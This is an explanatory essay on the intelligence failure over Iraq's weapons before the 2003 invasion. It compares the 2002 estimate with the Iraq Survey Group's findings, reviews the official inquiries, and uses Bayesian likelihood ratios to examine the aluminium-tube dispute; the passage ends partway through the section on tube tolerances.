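# The 2003 Iraq Weapons Intelligence Failure and Preventive War on Mistaken Estimates

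## The 2002 estimate, the war and what was found

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most also judged that it was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. A US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003 and removed its president, Saddam Hussein. Iraq turned out not to have these weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for them, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by the mid-1990s.

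Official inquiries in Washington and London later published much of what the agencies had known, including dissents and internal cables that governments normally keep secret for decades. Readers can therefore follow more closely than in most such cases how analysts reached a wrong estimate and how governments used it before the war.

### From the Gulf War to the invasion

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out in early 1991. That April, the UN Security Council passed resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (together, "weapons of mass destruction" or WMD) and any ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions would stay until Iraq complied. The Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, which inspected the chemical, biological and missile sites. The International Atomic Energy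 Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material, inspected the nuclear sites.

The inspectors destroyed a great deal, often despite Iraqi obstruction. After Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq disclosed far more about its past biological programme, and in 1996 the UN supervised the destruction of the main production plant, Al Hakam. Cooperation broke down in 1998. The inspectors left that December, and American and British aircraft bombed suspected weapons sites in Operation Desert Fox. For the next four years, the only inspections were the IAEA's routine yearly checks of Iraq's declared uranium. American intelligence had relied heavily on the inspectors. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the Senate's finding that, once they had gone, the United States had no human source in the country who knew about the suspected programmes.

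Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments less willing to live with that uncertainty, although those governments had learned little new about Iraq. Lord Butler, who led a British review of the intelligence, made this point in a statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). The British government decided in early 2002 that it needed stronger action on Iraq, but no new development in the intelligence prompted that decision. In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons.

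In the same month, with Congress already debating military action, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint written judgment of all US intelligence agencies. The agencies had never before produced one on Iraq's weapons programmes, according to the Senate committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* (2004). They finished the estimate on 1 October. The House voted to authorise the use of force on 10 October, and the Senate did so on 11 October.

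In November the Security Council passed resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Iraq let inspectors back in, now from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM. In December Iraq delivered a long declaration of its past programmes, which reviewers judged incomplete and mostly old. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the council. On 7 March the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. UNMOVIC was still overseeing the destruction of Iraqi missiles when the UN withdrew its inspectors later that month. The invasion began on the night of 19 to 20 March.

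### The agencies behind the estimate

George Tenet, as Director of Central Intelligence, ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and also spoke for the other intelligence agencies. The CIA led the work on most of the weapons questions. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, circulated the reports of Curveball, the Iraqi informant who was the main source for the claim about mobile germ factories. The Energy Department, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had specialists in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center studied foreign ground weapons, including rockets. Expertise in both centrifuges and rockets was relevant to a batch of aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy.

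The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, known as INR, was the only agency to reject the central nuclear claim. Its analysts accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep up relevant skills, but they did not think this amounted to a coherent programme. They declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. Energy Department analysts doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but still sided with the majority on the programme as a whole. Air Force intelligence dissented on Iraq's drones.

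In Britain the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote the assessments that ministers read, drawing on agents run by the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6).

### The claims and the findings

The table compares the main claims in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002), the summary at the front of the estimate, with the conclusions in the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the chapters that follow it. Some details of the findings come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), which made the same comparison at length. The agencies used "reconstitution" to mean Iraq restoring its ability to enrich uranium for a bomb.

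| Subject | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Reconstitution was under way, in the view of most agencies. Iraq would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009 unless it got fissile material from abroad. | Saddam ended the programme in 1991. No sign of a concerted effort to restart it, and the scientists' expertise had decayed. |
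| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make more. Most parts of the programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. | No stockpile and no mobile plants. No direct evidence of a military programme after 1996. |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agent, much of it new. | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. No credible sign of later production. |
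| Missile range | Iraq was deploying missiles that could exceed the UN's 150 km limit. | Correct. Both the Al Samud II and the Al Fat'h flew farther than 150 km. |
| Hidden Scuds | Iraq had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles with ranges of 650 to 900 km. | No evidence that Iraq kept any after 1991. An Iraqi document listed the fate of all 819 imported Scuds by serial number. |
| Drones | Iraq was developing a drone probably intended to deliver biological agents. | The drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. |

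The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) said of the agencies' nuclear, biological, chemical and drone claims that "these assessments were all wrong." It named missile ranges as almost the only thing the agencies had got right. That success was modest, because CIA modelling put one version of the Al Samud at 180 km, against a limit of 150 km, and the UN had ordered the Al Samud II destroyed before the war began.

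In the summary of their October 2002 estimate, the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but they also wrote that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes.

The Survey Group did conclude, however, that Saddam meant to recreate some of these weapons once sanctions ended, and that in 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Coalition troops also kept finding old chemical shells, about 500 by 2006. All of them appeared to date from before the 1991 war, and none belonged to an active stockpile. The shells do not support the estimate's claims of recent production and hundreds of tons of agent.

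The Survey Group's evidence had gaps. Many of the officials it questioned were in custody and feared prosecution. Looters or the regime itself had emptied some of the laboratories, and Iraq had too many ammunition depots to search them all. The investigators chose the sites that seemed most likely to hold weapons and checked testimony against captured documents. Charles Duelfer, who led the team when it reported, allowed for a small possibility that some weapons remained, as the British Iraq Inquiry later noted. But the team's negative result is hard to dismiss, because the investigators had free access to the country for more than a year and worked for a government that badly wanted the weapons found.

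### What each inquiry could examine

The Senate committee noted in 2006 that an analyst may do meticulous work and be completely wrong, or do sloppy work and be right by chance. The inquiries differ partly in whether they were examining the accuracy of the estimates or the quality of the work behind them, and their verdicts are easy to misuse without knowing what each was asked to examine.

The Senate committee began its review in June 2003 and published its first report in July 2004. To judge whether the analysts had reasoned soundly, its staff tried to ignore everything that investigators had found in Iraq since the war. They concluded that most of the major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. The committee left accuracy to a second phase, which led to the 2006 comparison. It also postponed the question of whether officials' public statements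 had matched the intelligence, and published its answer in 2008. The White House refused to let the committee see the President's Daily Briefs, the short intelligence articles that the president receives each morning.

Lord Butler's committee also reported in July 2004, in London, after less than six months' work. It covered the collection, assessment and use of intelligence on Iraq and other countries of concern. Its terms of reference excluded the reasons for going to war, and the Liberal Democrats, then the third party in Parliament, refused to take part because they thought the terms too narrow. The Iraq Inquiry records that Lord Hutton's earlier inquiry into the death of the weapons expert David Kelly had also set aside the question of whether the intelligence was strong enough to justify military action.

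President Bush created the WMD Commission, usually called Robb-Silberman after its two chairmen, in February 2004, and it reported in March 2005. Its members saw the daily briefs on Iraq's weapons and found them more alarmist than the estimate. They reported no evidence that political pressure had shaped the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) took the hardening of those judgments during 2002 as a sign, though not proof, of such pressure. In a footnote quoted in The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, the commission said its charter let it examine alleged pressure on the agencies but not how policymakers used the intelligence, which was "a separate issue".

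The last of the four main inquiries was the Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee. Gordon Brown's government set it up in 2009, and it reported in July 2016. It had by far the widest remit of the four, covering the decision to go to war, the conduct of the war and its aftermath, and no American inquiry had a comparable one. It did not rule on whether the invasion was legal, which Chilcot considered a matter for a court.

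### Preventive war and pre-emption

A state pre-empts when it strikes an enemy that is about to attack, and wages preventive war when it strikes to stop a threat that may arise later. Keller and Mitchell's *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication* illustrates the difference with two Israeli attacks. In 1967 Israel struck Egyptian forces that were massing in the Sinai desert, which is the textbook case of pre-emption. In 1981 it bombed Iraq's Osiraq nuclear facility to head off a danger at some unknown point in the future, which was prevention. Many lawyers read the UN Charter's article on self-defence as leaving room for pre-emption, but prevention has much weaker legal standing.

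The Bush administration blurred the distinction between preemption and prevention. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, it used the phrase "acting preemptively" but claimed a right to do so even if the time and place of the enemy's attack remained uncertain. Defenders of the strategy considered this a reasonable update to self-defence for an age of terrorism, in which an attacker may give no visible warning. Keller and Mitchell class the Iraq war as preventive because American officials justified it by a "gathering" threat rather than an imminent one.

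The 2002 estimate also suggests that the war was preventive rather than pre-emptive. US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was probably at least five years from having a nuclear bomb, and that Saddam was, for the time being, holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving it a stronger cause for war. A government that pre-empts an attack can usually point to troops on the move. The case against Iraq depended on what it was hiding and what Saddam would later do with it, so it relied much more on intelligence.

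### Priors and likelihood ratios

Judging a hidden weapons programme means combining what one already believed with evidence that is mostly ambiguous, and probability theory has a simple rule for doing it. The probability that someone gives a claim before weighing a new piece of evidence is the *prior*. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable that evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then reads:

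new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a baker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of mice in the storeroom, or odds of 1 to 4. One morning she finds a torn flour bag. In her experience, a storeroom with mice has a torn bag on 60 per cent of mornings, and one without mice on 20 per cent, because deliverymen tear bags too. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent.

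Mice can tear a bag, but she also needed to know how often deliverymen did. If they tore bags just as often, the ratio would be 1 and the torn bag would give her no reason to change her estimate. The starting odds matter as well. If she had started out 80 per cent sure it was mice, or odds of 4 to 1, the same bag would have raised the odds to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent.

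## How the surprise of 1991 set the starting assumption for 2002

Analysts had little on which to base their starting assumption about Iraq's weapons except Iraq's own record, and they had already badly underestimated Iraq twice.

### The surprises of 1991 and 1995

In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, US agencies had not detected a formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, so they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war, according to the WMD Commission, they discovered a programme far larger than any intelligence service had supposed. Iraq had begun enrichment work in the early 1980s, around the time Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor, and had tried several methods at once. One used electromagnets to separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. Another used centrifuges, of which Iraq had built four by 1990, two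 with foreign help.

Iraq at first tried to hide all this. Hussein Kamil, who ran the country's military industries, ordered his staff to collect the incriminating documents and equipment and move them from place to place. In early summer 1991 the IAEA confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment components, and Iraq admitted to the main programmes, though not to the full extent of its centrifuge work.

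The second surprise was biological. Before the war the agencies thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 UNSCOM presented Iraq with evidence of suspicious imports, Kamil defected, and Iraq admitted making 30,165 litres, about thirty times as much. It had also armed 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents and sent some of them to sites around the country.

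Iraq then conceded that it had produced more of the nerve agent VX than it had declared. In June 1998 American tests found traces of VX on fragments of an Iraqi warhead, although Iraq denied ever putting VX into weapons. A month later inspectors found an air force document suggesting that Iraq had used fewer chemical munitions against Iran in the 1980s than analysts had thought, so more might remain. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors keep the document.

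All these weapons dated from before 1991. But the discoveries showed that Iraq was still hiding parts of its past in 1998, and analysts took that as evidence that it was hiding current weapons too.

But Kamil also told his interviewers that the old chemical and biological material had been destroyed and that the programmes were moribund, as Robert Jervis (2010) notes in *Why Intelligence Fails*. The public heard instead that he had confirmed the programmes were continuing. Jervis, a political scientist whom the CIA hired to study the failure, could not find out who had spread this false version or why the agencies paid so little attention to what Kamil had actually said. The agencies had some reason to be cautious, since Kamil himself had organised the hiding of the nuclear documents. But they accepted what he revealed about the past, and his account of the present might at least have led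 them to consider whether the programmes had ended.

### The judgments from 1993 to October 2002

The table condenses the WMD Commission's history of what the agencies judged as the years went by.

| Period | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | Iraq is determined to restart its programme in secret but has not yet begun. | The agencies know little until Iraq's admissions of 1995. | Iraq could make agent within weeks of deciding to, but would need two to three years to rebuild the old programme. |
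| 1997–98 | No firm evidence of a restart. Iraq would need five to seven years to make fissile material for a bomb. | Iraq is hiding parts of its programme and will probably wait for sanctions or inspections to ease before making more agent. | Iraq could begin limited production within weeks of the end of sanctions and intrusive inspections. No reports confirm current production. |
| 1999 | Still no specific evidence, but Iraq has more opportunity now that the inspectors have left. | Iraq is reviving its programme and probably working to produce agents. | Iraq has 10 to 100 metric tons of agent and could make another 200. |
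| 2000–01 | In December 2000, no sign of major steps. From spring 2001 the CIA sees a restart in Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes. | Reports of mobile plants lead the agencies to raise their estimates. | No evidence of large-scale production. |
| October 2002 | Iraq is rebuilding its programme (moderate confidence). | Iraq has biological weapons (high confidence). | Iraq has chemical weapons (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 tons, and has resumed production. |

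The five to seven years in the nuclear column had no known starting date. In October 1997 the agencies' joint committee on atomic energy, which produced the figure, had no firm evidence that Iraq had started. But six years had passed since the Gulf War, and the committee's members could not be certain that it hadn't. If Iraq had started in 1991, it might be nearly finished. If it had not started, it would have no material before 2002. In 1998 some informants reported low-level theoretical research for a weapon, while others reported that all nuclear work had stopped.

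The October estimate's dates for an Iraqi bomb, 2007 to 2009, fit the same five-to-seven-year timeline, counted from 2002. INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, accepted the timeline but saw no compelling reason to think that Iraq had begun the work. The agencies therefore disagreed about whether Iraq had begun, and as late as December 2000 none had firm evidence that it had.

The chemical estimate rose too, and 100 tons, the maximum in 1999, became the minimum in October 2002. Analysts based that figure largely on how much agent Iraq might have made from precursor chemicals it could not account for. For the upper figure, they considered practical limits, such as the size of Iraq's stocks before the Gulf War.

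Some new evidence did arrive for each kind of weapon, mainly the tubes, Curveball's reports, and satellite pictures of trucks at ammunition depots. But tubes and trucks have ordinary uses, and the Americans had no direct control over the questioning of Curveball. Analysts also treated the three kinds of evidence as supporting one another more than they should have. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to conclude that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Jervis thinks such reasoning can be legitimate, since several doubtful reports may together make a good case, but he thinks the analysts should have said they were relying on it.

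Jervis doubts that political pressure, which the Carnegie Endowment suspected, explains much of the change in 2002. He points out that the reports of mobile plants arrived in 2000 and the CIA formed its view of the tubes in spring 2001, before the agencies were under significant pressure. The memory of 1991 had been affecting the agencies for much longer. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the national estimates, later wrote that in 2002 analysts had begun to fear they might "again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991."

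*Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review for the CIA by former senior intelligence officers, found that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on old assumptions that neither analysts nor the people directing intelligence collection had tested. Analysts had originally attached many qualifications to their judgments, but over the years those judgments became accepted as fact. Around the time of the October estimate, a CIA centre issued a long, detailed list of what analysts still needed to know about Iraq's weapons programmes. The list was based on the assumption that the programmes existed.

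### The burden of proof

The WMD Commission considered it reasonable for analysts to start from the hypothesis that Saddam still had some weapons of mass destruction and wanted more. He had used chemical weapons, had hidden weapons programmes before and after the Gulf War, and had failed to account for stocks he had declared. The commission criticised analysts for coming to presume the hypothesis was true and then wanting proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

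The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that, given Iraq's history of deception and its recent purchases, they could not imagine concluding that Iraq was *not* rebuilding its programme unless a very well-placed and reliable human source had specifically told them so. A highly placed source, apparently Iraq's foreign minister, did report while the agencies were drafting the October estimate. According to Jervis, the source's reports were so sensitive that they did not reach the working analysts. The senior officials who saw them took them as strong confirmation. The analysts also tended to attribute contrary evidence to Iraqi deception, so almost nothing they were likely to receive could have changed their minds.

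The diplomatic position probably made this way of thinking seem natural. American policy required Iraq to prove it had disarmed, and there is a good case for putting that burden on a state that has cheated before. But a burden of proof only decides who should lose the argument when the facts are unclear, and has no bearing on whether the weapons exist. The commission thought intelligence agencies should have held themselves to a more objective standard than the policy did.

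### Jervis's case that the inference was plausible

Jervis thinks that most post-war critics mistakenly assumed the agencies' reasoning must have been bad because their answer was wrong. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) later argued that few people would have noticed the agencies' excessive certainty if Saddam had turned out to have active programmes.

In his view, the inference was much more plausible than any of the alternatives. Saddam had pursued these weapons vigorously and had used chemical ones effectively. He had strong incentives to rebuild, along with money, skilled technicians and a good purchasing network. He also had no other apparent reason for obstructing the inspectors. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war reached the same general conclusion. Even opponents of the war did not propose an explanation close to the one investigators later accepted.

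Jervis concludes that better methods would mainly have lowered the agencies' confidence. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit but not a criminal conviction. He argues that a reasonable assessment in 2002 would have been that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. The agencies would also have told readers that much of the support for this judgement came from Iraq's past behaviour.

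Jervis does criticise the analysts severely on one point, their failure to realise how much of their conclusion came from plausibility. They accepted a weak report because it fitted what they believed, then treated it as an independent reason for believing it. In Bayesian terms, they counted the prior twice, once in the starting odds and again when they judged the strength of the evidence. For example, Iraqi officials admitted that they had considered making biological agents in trucks and had rejected the idea. Jervis argues that analysts found this admission impressive only because they already expected Iraq to be doing something of the kind.

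The agreement among foreign services is weaker support than it looks. The WMD Commission found that Western services had shared reports, and even analysis, without sharing the details of their sources, so several of them may have been repeating the same information. Jervis's argument is also weaker for nuclear weapons than for chemical ones. He thinks a single analyst largely drove the CIA's view of the tubes, and that with someone else in the job the agency would probably have ended up close to INR, which found the evidence insufficient either way. If so, the nuclear judgment depended a good deal on chance, and Iraq's record alone did not make an active programme the obvious conclusion.

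Like Jervis, the commission doubted that a better understanding of Iraqi politics would have changed the agencies' conclusions. It was more optimistic than Jervis about technical questions such as the tubes, which it thought careful analysts could have answered correctly from facts available at the time.

### Correction and over-correction

Jervis calls what happened after 1991 "overlearning", in which people who have made one serious mistake take care not to repeat it and so become likely to make the opposite one. The agencies did have a mistake to correct, because in 1990 they had relied too heavily on their failure to detect a coordinated programme as evidence that Iraq was years from a bomb.

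Likelihood ratios help show how large the correction should have been. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Iraq has an active nuclear programme, and a year passes without firm evidence of one. If there is no programme, she expects such a year 95 per cent of the time, allowing for the odd false alarm. Before 1991 she might have thought a real programme would stay hidden for a year only 30 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 30 divided by 95, or about 0.32, and her estimate falls from 70 to 42 per cent. After 1991 she knows Iraq is good at hiding things, so she raises the 30 per cent to 80. The ratio becomes 0.84, and her estimate falls only to 66 per cent.

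The analyst can reasonably give a quiet year much less weight than before, but it is still slight evidence against a programme. She has over-corrected if it leaves her estimate unchanged or raises it. One check, which the CIA's nuclear analysts would have failed, is to write down in advance what evidence would lower the estimate and then ask whether there is any realistic chance of receiving it.

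The surprise of 1991 was good evidence that Iraq could hide a nuclear programme, but weaker evidence that it had managed to build another by 2002, because its circumstances had changed. Iraq built the hidden programme in the 1980s with German engineers and imported parts. By 2002 it had been through a war that wrecked most of its main nuclear facilities, seven years of intrusive inspections and more than a decade of sanctions.

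The fear of missing something can also push an estimate too high. Analysts told the WMD Commission that the approaching war had affected their work. They leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, and the October estimate did not explain this to its readers. A commander may be right to issue gas masks when the risk of a chemical attack is 10 per cent, but someone deciding whether to start the war needs to know that the risk is 10 per cent.

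No formula gives the right prior for 2002, but the agencies' judgments from before the aluminium tubes and Curveball are a sensible guide. The chance that Iraq had leftover chemical agent was probably better than even, since it had made and used a great deal and had not accounted for all its precursors. The chance that it had restarted its nuclear programme was lower, perhaps one in three. Saddam probably still wanted a bomb and still had some of his scientists, but the agencies had looked for almost ten years and seen no major steps. To get from one in three to 80 per cent, an analyst would need evidence eight times as likely if Iraq had a programme as if it did not. Most of the agencies believed the tubes were evidence of that strength.

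## Judging dual-use purchases and facilities

The tubes were *dual-use*, a term for goods, buildings or vehicles that can serve both a suspected purpose and a civilian or conventional one. Most of what the agencies could observe in Iraq from outside was also dual-use. Analysts have to judge how well such evidence suits each use. The CIA closely studied whether the tubes suited centrifuges but hardly examined whether they suited rockets.

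### What a centrifuge rotor has to do

A uranium bomb needs metal that is mostly uranium-235, the lighter form, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. A gas centrifuge raises that share. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into the rotor, a thin-walled tube, capped at each end, that spins very fast in a vacuum. The heavier molecules press towards the wall, and the lighter ones collect nearer the centre. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant connects thousands of them with pipes.

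A centrifuge rotor separates isotopes better when it spins faster, but the spinning strains its wall, and a weak or unbalanced tube breaks apart. The rotor therefore has to be strong for its weight and very uniform. It should also be wide enough for the gas to flow properly. A small rocket's body must also be strong for its weight, because it has to contain the burning propellant and still fly. Rocket builders and centrifuge builders therefore sometimes buy the same metal.

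Iraq wanted tubes made of 7075-T6, a very hard aluminium alloy. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 of them, anodised and carefully packed. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes on its own, whatever their intended use, so an attempt to evade the ban was not a sign of a nuclear purpose.

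### The tubes, the rocket and the rotors

The measurements in the table come from *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003). David Albright had worked with the IAEA's inspectors in the 1990s and had publicly disputed the CIA's view of the tubes since September 2002. He drew partly on officials he did not name, but the measurements are not in dispute. The Zippe rotor is a 1950s design, and the table shows the version closest in size to Iraq's tubes. Iraq had tested the carbon-fibre rotor by 1990, with German help.

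| | Tubes Iraq sought, 2000–02 | Tubes Iraq bought for rockets in the 1980s | Zippe rotor | Iraq's carbon-fibre rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | Aluminium alloy | Carbon fibre |
| Diameter | 81 mm outside | 81 mm outside | 76 mm outside | About 146 mm inside |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm, cut to 868 mm | Under 400 mm | 614 mm |

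The tubes match the rocket tubes in every row. To make Zippe rotors from them, Iraq would have had to cut each one to less than half its length and shave off about two-thirds of the wall thickness.

The rocket was the Nasser 81, Iraq's copy of the Italian Medusa. After the 1991 war, Iraq declared a stock of 160,000 tubes for its rockets, and inspectors saw thousands of them. The Energy Department, or DOE, noted that Iraq had declared more than 65,000 of the tubes still in stock in 1996.

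### How the CIA and the Army missed the match

In its first assessment of the tubes, published on 10 April 2001, the CIA wrote that they "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", but gave no supporting details. The next day Energy Department analysts replied that the tubes were more likely for something else, perhaps ordinary weapons. They pointed out that the diameter was half that of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and that nobody had seen Iraq buying other centrifuge parts. Iraq was also haggling over the price through several agents, which seemed more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one.

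These analysts had not yet found an Iraqi weapon that fitted the tubes exactly, but according to the Senate Intelligence Committee they had found one by 9 May, almost seventeen months before the estimate.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center still concluded in September 2002 that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket cases. Its analysts thought the walls were too thick and the required precision was too high. But they did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001, and they had not looked up the precision required for the Medusa or for comparable American rockets. They also missed that rocket makers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used the same alloy. The CIA relied on the centre for expertise on rockets, and the centre's confidence made the CIA's nuclear analysts more confident too.

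In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the exact specifications of the Medusa rocket to see whether the tubes would fit. The CIA declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The WMD Commission calls this a textbook case of closing off an inquiry too early. It found that neither the CIA nor the DIA obtained the specifications until well after the invasion began.

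The CIA had a reasonable argument. Its analysts expected Iraq to build what it could, even if the result was poor, and old aluminium designs were the only centrifuges Iraq had made without much foreign help. One of these, named after the American physicist Jesse Beams, had walls more than 3 mm thick. Iraq had struggled to make rotors from special steel and could not produce suitable carbon fibre. Energy Department specialists replied that nobody had ever successfully enriched uranium on a production scale with the Beams design. Iraq had built two experimental Beams machines in the 1980s and dropped the design before putting uranium gas into either.

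The CIA's comparison was also selective. In January 2003 its main centrifuge analyst, known in the press as Joe, briefed the IAEA in Vienna with a table comparing the tubes with a Beams and a Zippe centrifuge. He left out the Iraqi rocket, though he had its measurements, according to Albright. Including it would have shown that the rocket was a closer match. When someone asked which Zippe centrifuge he meant, he admitted there were several sizes and he had picked the one that suited his conclusion.

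### The price and the coating

The estimate reported that Iraq was paying "up to" 17.50 dollars a tube and cited this high price as evidence of how much Iraq wanted the tubes. But the price was ordinary. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department 19.27 dollars a tube, even without the tight precision that Iraq required.

The CIA also described the purchases as highly secret. But one of Iraq's agents advertised for suppliers on an aluminium industry website, and another often faxed the exact dimensions to foreign companies. Iraq had taken far more trouble to hide its centrifuge purchases before 1991.

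The anodised coating also made sense for rockets, because it protects the tubes from corrosion. Iraq had stored its uncoated tubes outdoors in the 1980s and 1990s, and many had corroded, which can make a rocket jam or explode when fired. A centrifuge rotor does not need the coating, because bare aluminium resists corrosion by uranium gas.

### How many machines one bomb would take

The Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory tested the aluminium tubes and concluded that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq's carbon-fibre centrifuge had four to five times their capacity. The Energy Department calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of the aluminium centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The CIA's figure was similar, at 25,000 centrifuges for two bombs a year.

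Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. A plant of that size could produce 170 to 260 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for eight to ten bombs. No country trying to get its first bomb had ever run so many centrifuges.

CIA analysts took the size of the tube order as evidence of a huge plant. But even the smaller plant in the CIA's calculation would have needed 25,000 each of upper bearings, lower bearings and casings, plus 50,000 end caps, and nobody had detected Iraq buying them. Albright argues that Iraq was so careless about the tubes that some of these other purchases should have come to light too. Narrow rotors might also leak. A retired Oak Ridge expert calculated that losing 0.1 per cent of the gas would raise the number of machines needed from 25,000 to about 43,000.

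The tube order was a sensible size for a rocket factory. Iraq was making about 10,000 rockets a year, so its first order of 60,000 tubes would have lasted six years, and it had only about 7,000 good tubes left by the end of 2002. The IAEA learned these production figures only after inspections resumed that winter. Analysts in 2001 could have known the tubes' dimensions and that the other centrifuge parts were missing, but they could not have known that the rocket factory was about to run out of tubes.

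### The spin tests

The CIA also hired a contractor to test whether the tubes could survive being spun like a rotor. The first test reportedly reached 60,000 revolutions a minute, a rate at which the wall of an 81 mm tube moves at about 250 metres a second. The estimate cited the result as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable and noted that faster tests would follow.

The contractors ran those tests in January 2003, and the first results suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not distinguished failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. The contractors then sent a correction with new data. The CIA took this to show that the tubes could spin at 90,000 revolutions a minute, or about 380 metres a second at the wall, but Energy Department experts thought the data did not support that conclusion. A former senior intelligence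 official told the WMD Commission that the tests had inflamed the dispute.

Even an undisputed success in the spin tests would have been weak evidence of why Iraq wanted the tubes, because tubes ordered for rockets would have been made of the same strong alloy and would probably have spun just as well. A clear failure would have been strong evidence that Iraq did not want them for centrifuges.

### From "could be" to "is"

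All the agencies agreed that Iraq *could* use the tubes for centrifuges. When the CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' most likely use, it stressed that they agreed on this point. Many analysts at the CIA and the DIA took the agreement as evidence that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme.

That agreement covered only half of the likelihood ratio, because the analysts also had to estimate how likely Iraq was to order such tubes without a centrifuge programme.

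Suppose an analyst starts with a one-in-three chance that Iraq has restarted its centrifuge programme. She believes the tubes are poorly suited to rockets, so she gives only a 2 per cent chance that Iraq would order them for rockets. If the programme has restarted, she adds a 14 per cent chance that Iraq would order them for centrifuges. The order is then eight times as likely with a programme (16 per cent) as without one (2 per cent), so learning of it raises her estimate from 33 to 80 per cent.

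Then she learns that Iraq already makes a rocket from tubes of exactly this alloy and size. She raises the chance of an order for rockets to 30 per cent. Iraq would want rocket tubes whether or not it had a secret centrifuge programme, so she counts the 30 per cent on both sides of the ratio. She also lowers the chance of an order for centrifuges to 2 per cent, because centrifuge designers could have chosen many other sizes and would have matched the rocket's only by coincidence. The ratio is now 32 to 30, and her estimate rises only from 33 to 35 per cent.

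Iraq might have deliberately chosen the rocket's size as a disguise. Ja'far Diya' Ja'far, who had run Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, said after the war that this would not have been very useful because Iraq had trouble importing anything at all. Even if the possibility of a disguise raises the 2 per cent to 10, the ratio is only 40 to 30 and the estimate is 40 per cent.

These percentages are invented, and an analyst could defend somewhat different ones. But the difference between 80 per cent and 35 or 40 per cent comes mainly from one fact about Iraqi rockets, which the Energy Department had found by May 2001.

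### What the rocket explanation left open

The tubes' *tolerances* were the hardest thing to explain, because they seemed oddly tight for a cheap, unguided rocket. A tolerance is how far a finished part may stray from its specified size or weight. Iraq's 1997 rocket drawings let the outer diameter vary by 0.2 mm either way. By 2002 Iraq was asking suppliers for tubes no wider than 81 mm and at most 0.1 mm narrower. The permitted variation in a tube's weight fell from 150 grams either way to 30.

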